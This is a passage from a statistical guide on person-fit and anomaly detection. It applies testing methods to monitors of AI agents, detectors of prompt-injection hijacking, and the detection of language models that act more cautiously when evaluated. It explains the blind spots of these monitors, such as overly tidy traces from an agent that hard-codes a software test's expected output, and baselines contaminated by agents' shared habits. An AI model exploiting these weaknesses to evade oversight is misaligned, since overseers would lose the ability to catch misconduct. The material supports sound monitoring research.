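new weight = w − c × r, where r = P′ / (P(1 − P)) and c = Σ P′w / Σ P′r

In the Rasch model, r is 1 for every item, and c is an average of the examinee's log-odds on the items, weighted most heavily toward items near even odds. The correction therefore compares each item's log-odds with that average instead of with zero, the value for even odds. The corrected statistic is usually called l_z*.

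Snijders's version also shifts the mean when the analyst uses certain kinds of ability estimate. Sinharay shows that the shift is unnecessary, although textbooks and software adopted it, and that it can do harm on short tests. In simulations with 12 items and one common ability estimate, the version with the shift flagged 1.6% of normal examinees at the 1% level and 5.5% at the 5% level. The version without it flagged 1.2% and 4.2%. (These figures come from the corrected text of October 2026. The version that appeared earlier in the year contained an error.)

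Snijders's correction, l_z*, fixes the variance of l_z but not its skew. On short tests the null distribution has a long tail of low values, as the five-item example showed. In uncorrected l_z, the narrow spread partly offsets this tail, so correcting only the spread can cause too many normal examinees to be flagged. Gorney and colleagues found that l_z* often flagged too many at the 1%, 2% and 5% levels, while uncorrected l_z flagged too few at every level they tried.

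Gorney and colleagues therefore adjust for skewness as well:

adjusted l_z* = l_z* − skewness × (l_z*² − 1) / 12

If l_z* is −2.5 and the skewness is −0.6, the adjustment raises the value to −2.24, so it no longer falls below the 1% threshold of −2.33. In the simulations, this adjustment kept false positives close to the intended rate with little loss of detection. Gorney and colleagues recommend it for any threshold stricter than 10%.

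### A wrong model can mistreat one group

The corrections all assume that the IRT model is right. Hong, Monroe and Falk (2020), in *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, simulated answers from one model and analysed them with another. For some pairs of models, the false-positive rate was greatly inflated at particular ability levels, even though the rate over all examinees looked fairly accurate. This inflation was most likely at extreme abilities.

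The Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing. It might predict that a weak examinee has a 5% chance on a hard multiple-choice item, when a blind guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time. On ten such items, the model predicts an average of half a success, but the examinee gets two or three. Each success makes a large negative contribution to a statistic like l_z, which can therefore flag weak examinees for guessing, even though nearly everyone guesses when stuck. Strong examinees are less affected because they rarely have to guess.

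An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate among weak examinees. If the rate is 17% in the weakest fifth of examinees and 2% in each of the other fifths, the average is 5%. A programme that aimed for 5% would meet its target, but its weakest examinees would face more than eight times the others' risk of a false accusation. Gorney and colleagues checked each fifth of the ability range and found that their adjusted statistics had similar false-positive rates in all of them. But they generated and analysed the answers with the same model, so the result is little evidence of how the statistics perform when the model is wrong.

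Their example with real data is harder to interpret for this reason. It comes from a licensing examination with 170 scored items and 1,644 examinees. The testing programme had investigated and identified 61 items as compromised and 48 examinees as probable cheats. The statistics flagged a much larger share of the 48 than of the others, which is encouraging, but they also flagged more of the others than the chosen thresholds implied. Gorney and colleagues infer that some of these people were aberrant too, either because the investigation missed them or because they behaved oddly in some other way. That may be right, but the analysis used a Rasch model, and a poorly fitting model could produce the same excess without any more cheats. Even on this long test, adjusting for skewness reduced the flags among the others without losing any among the 48.

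### Aberrant cases in the calibration sample

To compute l_z, researchers first estimate the difficulty of the items from a sample of answers, called the calibration sample. They often assume that this sample contains only normal examinees. Meijer (1996), in *The influence of the presence of deviant item score patterns*, used simulated data to test what happens when it doesn't, with a person-fit statistic called ZU3. The more misfitting examinees the sample contained, the fewer of them the statistic detected.

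Cheaters in the calibration sample make an item look easier, which makes one another's correct answers look more normal. Suppose that honest examinees of a certain ability pass a hard item 10% of the time, and that a fifth of the calibration sample has seen the answer and passes it 90% of the time. The observed pass rate is then 26%. If the analyst takes this as the normal probability, a cheater's correct answer contributes −0.77 to the numerator of l_z instead of −1.98.

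H^T has no item parameters to corrupt, but it compares each person with the rest of the group, which can be worse. In the earlier class of five, one examinee passed only the two hardest items. If four more examinees with the same pattern join the class, each of these five has an H^T of 0.23, just above the .22 cut-off. The four ordinary examinees get between −0.19 and −0.72, so the test flags all four of them and none of the five aberrant ones. The test can mislead in the same way on a panel of ten raters if nine become harsher and it flags the tenth.

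One remedy is to purify the sample by estimating the parameters, removing the examinees who misfit, and repeating the process. Meijer's results suggested that this can restore some of the lost power. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* applies a similar idea to ability estimates, because a cheat's extra correct answers raise the cheat's estimated ability and make success on hard items look less surprising.

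However, purification works only if the first round, which uses the contaminated estimates, catches at least some of the aberrant examinees. In the class of nine, it would remove the four honest people and stop. Even in a mostly clean sample, each round can remove some unusual examinees who are not aberrant. The remaining sample is then more uniform than the population, so the next unusual person stands out more.

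### Answers that fit too well

Most users of l_z look only for low values, which mean that a pattern is improbable. But IRT models also predict some disorder. On the 50-item test, the examinee from the original example should fail a few of the easy items and pass a few of the hard ones. The chance of doing neither is about 1 in 700. In that case l_z is +2.58, and a one-sided test rates the examinee's answers as the most normal possible.

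*Person Fit Statistics: What is Their Purpose?* (2001), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, argues that person-fit measurement should also identify answer patterns that are "too probable". A pattern that is too orderly can mean that something has constrained the answers. For example, the scoring may count items the examinee never reached as wrong. If the items run from easy to hard, a slow examinee then has an unbroken run of correct answers followed by only wrong ones. In an attitude survey, the respondent may have fallen into a habit of answering in a particular way. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* adds a curriculum effect, in which a student has mastered everything the school taught but the test also includes harder material it didn't teach.

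All of this can distort the measurement, even though none of it is cheating. The length of a logit depends on how random the answers are. When a constraint removes some of the randomness, differences between people and between items look larger than they are. If the constraint affects only some examinees, it distorts only part of the scale.

Infit and outfit can find such patterns if the programme sets a lower limit as well as an upper one. The perfectly orderly examinee has an infit of 0.47 on the 50-item test, far below the lower limit that the in-basket study set for its raters.

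### Detectors that learn what is normal

A monitor that learns a baseline from past traces of AI agents is in much the same position as an analyst with a calibration sample, but it has no counterpart to Snijders's formula, because nobody has worked out the null distribution for an arbitrary learned detector. The operator therefore has to set the threshold by experiment. Psychometricians do the equivalent with resampling methods, simulating many normal data sets and putting each one through the full analysis. The operator can run the monitor's whole procedure on normal traces that were not used to learn the baseline. If the monitor first estimates something from the trace, such as the type of task, the test must include that step, because it can absorb misfit just as an ability estimate does.

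Measuring the false-positive rate takes a lot of normal traces. If the true rate is 1%, the rate measured from 1,000 of them will usually fall between about 0.4% and 1.6%. That is precise enough for an overall rate, but the work of Hong, Monroe and Falk suggests that an overall rate isn't enough. If only 50 of the traces involve moving a database, the operator should expect an average of 0.5 false flags among them at a rate of 1% and 2.5 at a rate of 5%. A count of zero or one would be compatible with either rate.

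Setting traces aside for a trial doesn't help with contamination, because the reserved traces come from the same agents as the traces used for learning. If the agents already had a bad habit when the learning began, the habit is in both sets, and the trial will show a low rate of flags. The problem could be much worse than in a testing programme, where cheats are usually a minority. Copies of one model tend to share their habits, so the class of nine, with its aberrant majority, may be closer to the usual case for agents. Somebody has to judge whether the baseline behaviour is acceptable, however common it is, for instance by reading a sample of the traces.

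A monitor can also mislead if it tests in only one direction, flagging traces that are improbable but not those that are unusually tidy. A programming agent that works honestly runs commands that fail, misreads files and backtracks. One that finds the expected output of a software test and writes it into the program may produce a short trace with no errors, which the monitor could rank among the safest.

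## Why are most flags wrong when deviance is rare?

A monitor that flags only 1% of normal sessions can still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags if few sessions are truly deviant. The share of sessions that are truly deviant is called the base rate.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions, of which 20 are deviant. The monitor detects 90% of the deviant sessions and flags 1% of the normal ones. It raises 18 true flags and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged sessions are deviant. This share is the monitor's precision:

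precision = base rate × detection rate / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both deviant and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged for any reason. In the example, the fraction is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998), or 0.153.

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

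Before the flag, the odds that a session was deviant were 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The flag is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by 90, but that raises them only to 90 to 499, or about a 15% chance that the session is deviant. Catching all 20 deviant sessions would raise precision only to 17%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 27%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.18%.

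### Careless answers are common and detected fraud is rare

Base rates in testing can be high or low. *More than just noise* defines careless responding as failing to read or properly process the questions, so that the answers don't reflect what the survey is meant to measure. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 studies that recruited paid participants online and estimated that 11.7% of participants responded carelessly (95% confidence interval 7.6% to 16.5%).

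The share of participants classed as careless varied widely between individual studies. One that recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk used eight checks and classed 446 of its 1,010 participants as careless. Another, on Prolific, flagged 4 of 812, and its only check was a question about when the participant had last flown to Mars. Jones and colleagues found higher rates on Mechanical Turk and in studies with more checks, so the estimates probably depend partly on how thoroughly the researchers checked.

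Fraud in a supervised examination can be much rarer. Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016), in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, found signs that 2 of 1,172 candidates had known several questions in advance, and found no such candidates in another examination. By contrast, *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* cites surveys of American medical students in which 4.7% to 58% admitted to cheating. But the 58% is the share who had cheated at least once during medical school, not the share who cheated in any one examination.

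The base rate makes a huge difference to what a flag is worth. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes an index by McLeod that detected 80% of examinees with advance knowledge while flagging 3% of honest ones, on a 28-item test with 15 leaked items. With those two rates, precision would be:

| Base rate | Source of the base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | Pooled estimate of careless respondents | 78% |
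| 4.7% | Lowest survey figure for medical students | 57% |
| 0.17% | Two of 1,172 licensure candidates | 4% |

In an examination with 1,172 candidates and two cheats, the index would raise an average of 1.6 true flags and 35 false ones. These figures are only illustrative, because a test for carelessness would have its own error rates and the two licensure candidates were only suspected of cheating.

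A p-value doesn't take the base rate of cheating into account. A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of honest examinees would give answers at least that suspicious, not that this examinee has a 1% chance of being honest. *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests* (Linden and Lewis, 2015) therefore proposed reporting the posterior odds of cheating instead, which combine the evidence from the answers with the odds of cheating before the answers are seen. The difficulty is that someone has to supply those prior odds.

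### Testing many raters at once

False flags also accumulate when a programme runs many tests. If it tests 100 stable raters for drift at the 5% level, it should expect five false flags. The chance of getting none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Suppose instead that five of the 100 have drifted and the test detects 80% of such cases. The programme can then expect 4 true flags and 4.75 false ones, so a flagged rater is slightly more likely to be stable than to have drifted.

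An operator has the same problem when testing 100 agents, or when testing one agent for 100 kinds of unusual behaviour. Repeating the tests every week creates more opportunities for false alarms.

Comparing people in pairs makes the number of tests grow much faster. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* searched for pairs of examinees whose answers were suspiciously similar. Its courses averaged 247 examinees, or 30,381 possible pairs. At the 5% level, about 1,500 innocent pairs would look suspicious. The study therefore used the Šidák correction, which lowers the level for each pair to keep the chance of any false flag in the whole set at the chosen limit. For 30,381 independent tests and a limit of 5%, that level is 1 − 0.95^(1/30,381), or about 0.0000017. Only pairs with extremely similar answers would be flagged, so many real cases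 of copying may go unnoticed.

### Controlling the share of false flags

A programme that can tolerate a few false flags may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. For 100 raters and a target of 10%, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 0.001, the second with 0.002, the third with 0.003 and so on. The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that rater and everyone earlier in the list.

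Suppose nine raters have p-values below 0.05, and the five smallest are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0021, 0.0035 and 0.012. The fourth value, 0.0035, is within its limit of 0.004, but the fifth, 0.012, exceeds its limit of 0.005. If no later value is within its limit, the programme flags four raters. An ordinary test at the 5% level would have flagged all nine. To limit the chance of any false flag to 10%, the programme would have to flag only raters with p-values below about 0.001, which would leave two.

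The 10% is an average over many uses of the method, so it may not hold in any particular batch. If no rater has drifted, the method will still flag somebody in about one batch in ten, and every flag in that batch will be false. The 10% also depends on accurate p-values. If a person-fit statistic comes from a model that doesn't account for guessing, weak examinees can have p-values that are far too small, and the method can't correct them.

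*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (Chen, Lu and Moustaki, 2019) uses probabilities of guilt instead of p-values. Its model uses answers and response times to look for leaked questions and the people who knew them. The programme then flags examinees, starting with those most likely to have cheated, and stops before the average probability of innocence among those flagged reaches a limit.

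Suppose five examinees have probabilities of cheating of 99.9%, 99%, 97%, 90% and 60%. If the programme limits the average probability of innocence among flagged examinees to 5%, it flags the first four, whose average is 3.5%. But the examinee at 90% has a 10% chance of being innocent, twice the limit, so controlling the average for the group doesn't protect each person in it. Chen and colleagues also assume that their model of normal answering is correct and that advance knowledge explains every departure from it. They advise programmes to seek other evidence before acting on a flag.

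Neither method strengthens the evidence, so reducing false flags usually means missing more deviant sessions. Suppose the monitor in the 10,000-session example gives each session a score, and scores for deviant and non-deviant sessions each follow a normal curve with the same spread. If the operator raises the threshold until only one flag in ten is false, the monitor will catch about 9 of the 20 deviant sessions instead of 18.

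### Detectors of hijacked agents

Researchers often test agent monitors on data in which deviance is far more common than an operator would expect. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026), Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. In the test sets that mixed normal and deviant cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share to test how the detectors performed when attacks were rare.

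An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted, for instance in an email or a web page, instead of the user's. To test detectors of such attacks, Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Their test set had 831 attacked traces and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives, which are easy to mistake for attacks.

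One detector, which combined a count of each tool's calls with features such as trace length, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. This means that a randomly chosen attacked trace had about an 88% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the comparison always takes one trace of each kind, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

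Abbasi and colleagues used training data to set a threshold that caught 80% of attacks. On the test set, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless traces. Half of the test traces were attacks, so about 80% of its flags were right. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its flags would be right. Out of 1,000 sessions, the detector would flag 203, and about 15 of those would be attacks. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, 0.4% of its flags would be right.

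A small neural network that read the tool calls in order improved AUROC only modestly, to 0.936, but tripled precision at a 2% attack rate, to 23.8%, because it flagged only 4.5% of harmless traces. It also caught fewer attacks (68.2%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many traces to be useful, so it is a poor guide to a detector's performance at the one threshold an operator chooses.

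Precision also depends on the kind of harmless work the agents do. The detector that counted tool calls flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless traces that look suspicious. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The same detector could therefore be a third as precise at a company whose agents often do legitimate work that looks suspicious as at a company whose agents rarely do.

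One detector, which used the full text of each trace, flagged none of the 825 harmless ones. With so few harmless traces, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which at a 2% attack rate would mean a precision of about 77% rather than 100%. More seriously, it had learned quirks of the synthetic data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, and there is no reason to expect that difference in real attacks.

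Abbasi and colleagues also tried AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta's LlamaFirewall that has a language model check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it with Llama 3.3 70B on recorded agent runs from another collection, AgentDojo. It flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-positive rate fell to 3.8% and precision rose to 32%. But on AgentDrift, the same prompt and model had a precision of only 5.4%.

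AlignmentCheck also has a multiplicity problem within each trace, because it flags the whole trace if a single step looks suspicious. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, a harmless eight-step trace would have a 15% chance of being flagged, and a harmless 40-step trace would have a 55% chance. So a monitor that looks accurate on short tasks could flag most long ones.

### Recomputing the SafetyDrift results

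A trace can end in a violation even though every step looks harmless. An agent might read customer records, save a summary and email it to someone outside the company. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible, and converts these into one of five risk levels. It then uses a Markov chain, here a table of the probabilities of moving from each level to every other, to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. If that chance is too high, the monitor intervenes.

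Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 38 traces with violations and 34 safe ones. They compared it with a language model that judged each step separately and with a simple rule that flagged certain kinds of tool use. More than half the traces contained violations. The last column shows what precision would be if only 1% did and the other rates stayed the same:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
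|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 94.7% | 11.8% | 90% | 7.5% |
| Language-model judge | 52.6% | 38.2% | 61% | 1.4% |
| Tool-use rule | 44.7% | 55.9% | 47% | 0.8% |

At a 1% base rate, a flag from the judge hardly changes the probability of a violation. A flag from the tool-use rule lowers it, because the rule flags a larger share of safe traces than of violating ones.

The Markov monitor's 7.5% precision is very uncertain because its false-positive rate comes from 4 flags among 34 safe traces. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 5% to 27%. If the detection rate stays at 94.7%, precision could range from about 3% to 16%.

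The violations were also concentrated in certain kinds of task, which makes the test easier than it looks. In the full set of 357 traces, violations occurred in all 100 communication traces and 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but in only 6 of the 157 traces from system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling trace and no others would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe traces, nearly the same as the Markov monitor's results on its 72 test traces.

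The Markov monitor is told the type of task, so it may have learned little beyond which types usually went wrong in this experiment. In a company where only 1% of sessions contain violations, most communication sessions would be safe, but the monitor might still flag many of them. Its false-positive rate would then be well above 11.8%, and the 7.5% estimate would be too optimistic. Some of the labeled violations may also not have been real. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their labels depended on which tools an agent used and could not show whether it had removed the private details before sending an email.

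### Auditing sessions that nobody flagged

All these calculations need a base rate, which operators rarely know. Testing programmes have the same difficulty. Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors* that experts usually review only flagged examinees, so the programme cannot observe how many cheats it misses. They propose a system that chooses a limited number of people for review after each test and learns from the results. Choosing only the most suspicious people finds more cheats now, but including some less suspicious people gives the system more to learn from.

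It is tempting to work out the base rate from the number of flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the 10,000-session example, the monitor flagged 1.178% of sessions, and the formula correctly estimates that 0.2% were deviant. If the operator assumes a false-positive rate of 0.9% instead of the true 1%, the estimate rises to 0.31%. If they assume 1.1%, it falls to 0.09%. Most flags are false when deviance is this rare, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimate.

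A more reliable approach is to review a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose the operator has reviewed all 118 flagged sessions and found 18 deviant ones. The operator then reviews a random 300 of the 9,882 unflagged sessions and finds one deviant session. This suggests that about 33 of the unflagged sessions are deviant (9,882 / 300), for a total of 51 and a base rate of 0.5%. The monitor's detection rate would then be 18 out of 51, or 35%, far below the 90% the operator had assumed.

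But one case is very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged sessions that are deviant is about 0.008% to 1.8%, or 1 to 180 sessions. The base rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, and the detection rate from 9% to 95%.

Even if reviewers find no deviant sessions in a sample of 300, the monitor might still have missed almost 100, because the upper 95% limit on the deviance rate among unflagged sessions is roughly 3/300, or 1%. If the monitor had missed only two, as in the original example, the audit would have a 94% chance of finding neither. To rule out five or more misses with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 4,500 of the unflagged sessions and find none that were deviant. A small audit can therefore reveal that a monitor misses hundreds of cases, but it can't confirm that a monitor catches 90% of them.

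The operator can get more from the same auditing effort by sampling more heavily among sessions that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well if most misses are near the threshold. It works badly if the monitor gives some deviant sessions very low scores, because the sample then includes fewer sessions with such scores.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge 0.5% of normal sessions to be deviant, an audit of 300 sessions will produce 1.5 false discoveries on average, more than the single case in the example. Fauss and colleagues assume that expert review always settles whether someone belongs to the group they are looking for, which they call probably their most controversial assumption. At least when the base rate is low, a second reviewer should check every session the first judges deviant.

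### When low precision is acceptable

An operator might reply that 15% precision is good enough. In the 10,000-session example, reviewers find 18 deviant sessions by reading 118 traces, or one for every six or seven they read. If they picked traces at random, they would have to read about 500 to find each one. At ten minutes a trace, reading the flagged sessions takes about 20 hours, which is worthwhile if a single missed session could mean stolen data or a deleted database.

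Decision theory supports this reply. Chen and colleagues give false positives and misses weights that sum to 1, and show that the best policy is to flag a case when its probability of deviance exceeds the weight of a false positive. *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud* (2026) also bases its decision rule on a posterior probability. The threshold is 90% if accusing an honest examinee is nine times as bad as missing a cheat, but 0.1% if missing a deviant session is 999 times as bad as reading a normal one. A single testing programme may even want different thresholds for people and questions, because Chen and colleagues suggest that in an important examination, keeping a leaked question can be worse than discarding a sound one.

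The reply depends on what happens after a flag, though. If the monitor stops an agent automatically instead of sending its trace to a reviewer, about 100 users lose their work so that the operator can stop 18 deviant sessions. The reply also depends on the number of sessions. With a million a day and the same rates, the monitor would raise almost 12,000 flags a day, which would take nearly 2,000 hours to read. The operator would have to raise the threshold, find a faster way to check flags or leave most of them unread.

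Reviewers are raters too, and their standards can drift even when they have time to read every flagged trace. A reviewer who has just dismissed a long run of false alarms may be quicker to dismiss the next flag. Reviewers might then find fewer than 18 deviant sessions in their 20 hours of reading, and the monitor would appear even less precise than it is.

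## Do person-fit statistics work on language models and agents?

Person-fit statistics work on language models that answer a fixed set of questions, as long as the odd behaviour affects only some of the answers and the norms come from other models. An agent's trace meets few of these conditions.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated language models as examinees and eight safety benchmarks as their exams. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of these eight contain harmful requests, which a model should refuse, but one contains harmless requests that merely look harmful, and another tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The team collected answers to 5,255 prompts from up to 192 models, scored each answer as safe or unsafe, and fitted an IRT model to each benchmark:

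P(safe answer) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

"Ability" here means a tendency to give the answers that the benchmark rewards, so high ability isn't always good. Models with high ability on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to have low ability on the set of harmless ones, so HarmBench partly measures a readiness to refuse anything. Across the eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed l_z on HarmBench alone. Computing it over all eight benchmarks would assume one general safety ability, and might flag a model merely for being both truthful and lax about refusing.

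### Selective and uniform caution

Sandbagging usually means doing badly in an evaluation on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the word for models that behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and in their experiment the models looked safer than usual. The researchers told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

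The test used 196 HarmBench items and flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models. The normal curve would have put the cutoff at −1.28, but l_z does not follow that curve when ability is estimated, as Sinharay stresses, so a cutoff taken from real models is safer. The instruction came in three wordings, one plain, one built around a persona and one that mentioned an incentive:

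| Where the model was cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | Share of all runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective caution disturbs the pattern of answers. Suppose a model normally refuses 20% of the requests in its weakest category and now refuses ten out of ten. Each refusal contributes about −1.1 to the numerator of l_z. A higher ability estimate would make these refusals more likely but the model's unsafe answers elsewhere less likely, so the estimate can't rise far. In the experiment, selective caution raised the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits.

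Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits. In a Rasch model, a shift of that size turns refusal chances of 20%, 50% and 80% into 58%, 84% and 96%. An ordinary model that is 1.69 logits stricter would have the same chances. Because l_z compares the answers with an ability estimated from those same answers, it cannot reveal that the model used to be laxer. Longer tests don't solve this. With the plain wording, l_z flagged 2 of 11 uniformly cautious runs on 196 items and 1 of 11 on 100 items.

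l_z flagged seven of the ten uniform runs with the incentive wording, but only four of the other 21. The reason is unclear. The wording may have made the models more cautious on some items than on others, so that no single ability fitted, but ten runs are too few to conclude much. Even the 90% rate for targeted caution has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 98%, assuming the 31 runs were independent.

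### Comparing a model with its own past

An auditor who knows how strict the model was before can easily detect uniform caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and flagged the model if the estimate had moved by more than measurement error on a 40-item test would normally explain. This check caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. Together, this check and l_z caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups.

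Using both tests also produces more false flags. If the ability check wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary models, independently of l_z, the combined rate would be 14.5%, up from 10% with l_z alone. The check also relies on the earlier answers being honest, since a model that was equally cautious when the auditor collected them would show no shift.

A third test checks whether a service has substituted one model for another, which a customer who reaches the model over the internet can't see. Two models can have the same ability but fail different items. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models, yet the models in those 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. An auditor can therefore store a model's answers as a fingerprint and later compare them, item by item, with new answers from the service that claims to run it.

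Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected fresh answers to 500 items from 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries, which probably ran the same model. The two entries' answers differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, while each entry's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 10.0% to 10.2%.

A model's results on the same items often differ between runs, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and how often depends heavily on the items and the scoring. The median rate of disagreement was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small change in an answer near the scoring threshold can change the result. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when 2.0% was expected from resampling alone, which is strong evidence of a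 change. The same figure would look much less remarkable against the 25% median, so an auditor needs repeated answers from the particular service under suspicion.

### Precision with 171 ordinary models

If 1% of models sandbag selectively and l_z catches 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, the precision formula gives

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

For uniform caution, which has a detection rate of 35%, precision would be 3.4%. An auditor of 200 models might accept this because only about 20 falsely flagged models would need to be examined again.

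A stricter cutoff would help, but 171 models are too few to measure how much. The one or two most unusual models would determine the cutoff for a 1% false-positive rate. Even if a cutoff flagged none of the 171, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1.8%. At that rate, with detection still at 90%, precision would be 34%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models told to be cautious, and none trained to avoid detection.

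### When the norms come from people

Ordinary chatbots look aberrant by human standards. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) showed this in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, a study aimed at catching students who cheat with chatbots. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer a chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam, and mixed their answers with those of real students. On four person-fit statistics, the chatbots had significantly more aberrant patterns than the students in all 24 comparisons. This difference is useful for catching cheats, but the chatbots had only answered the questions, so a pattern that is aberrant by human standards does not by itself show someone monitoring a chatbot that anything is wrong with it.

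Much of the difference probably comes from items that are hard for one group and easy for the other. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave the same chemistry test to six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On one question, 92% of students were right but only 48% of the chatbots' answers were. On another, 48% of students were right and 98% of the chatbots' answers were. An analysis of differential item functioning, which compares people and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of the test, flagged 10 of the 22 questions.

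If we take those shares as probabilities, a chatbot's wrong answer to the first question adds −2.2 to the numerator of l_z under the students' norms, but about +0.04 under the chatbots' own norms. A few such questions could be enough for the students' norms to flag a chatbot that answers as chatbots usually do.

A language model can also be too predictable. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) used the answers of 6,245 Korean adults to estimate the difficulty of 14 survey items about digital skills. They then had the model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. On 12 of the 14 items, the model's answers had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for the human answers. When the model answered again as the same person, its results varied about a third as much as the human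 norms implied.

The other two items, both about scanning a device for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78, because the model treated the task as far harder than people did. A programme that applied limits meant for human data to these results would have flagged almost every item as too high or too low. But it couldn't have used infit to pick out the artificial respondents, because on the computer items infit was below 0.70 for 43% of them and 38% of the real people.

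Norms estimated from a model's own answers can hide its misfit. When Song and Hong re-estimated the item difficulties this way, the low infit disappeared because the excess regularity now showed up as a wider spread of difficulties. Norms from similar models can likewise hide a fault they all share, but human norms can make ordinary model behaviour look deviant. Norms from other models are therefore the better choice for finding one odd model among many.

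Even with norms from other models, a flag may have a simple explanation, such as lucky guessing. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave medical exam questions to 71 ordinary language models. A version of l_z flagged models at every level of ability, but weak ones most often. The flagged weak models tended to have answered several very hard questions correctly. Luo and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format. But the questions were multiple-choice and the IRT model made no allowance for guessing, so luck could have produced some of these flags, as it does with weak human examinees.

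### Steps that depend on each other

All these studies used answers to separate questions. IRT assumes that such answers are independent once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains informally that answers to two items should correlate only because stronger respondents do better on both. Items that share a passage or can be solved with the same trick often violate this assumption, even when the model keeps no memory between items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found such dependence among the items of a popular set of benchmarks.

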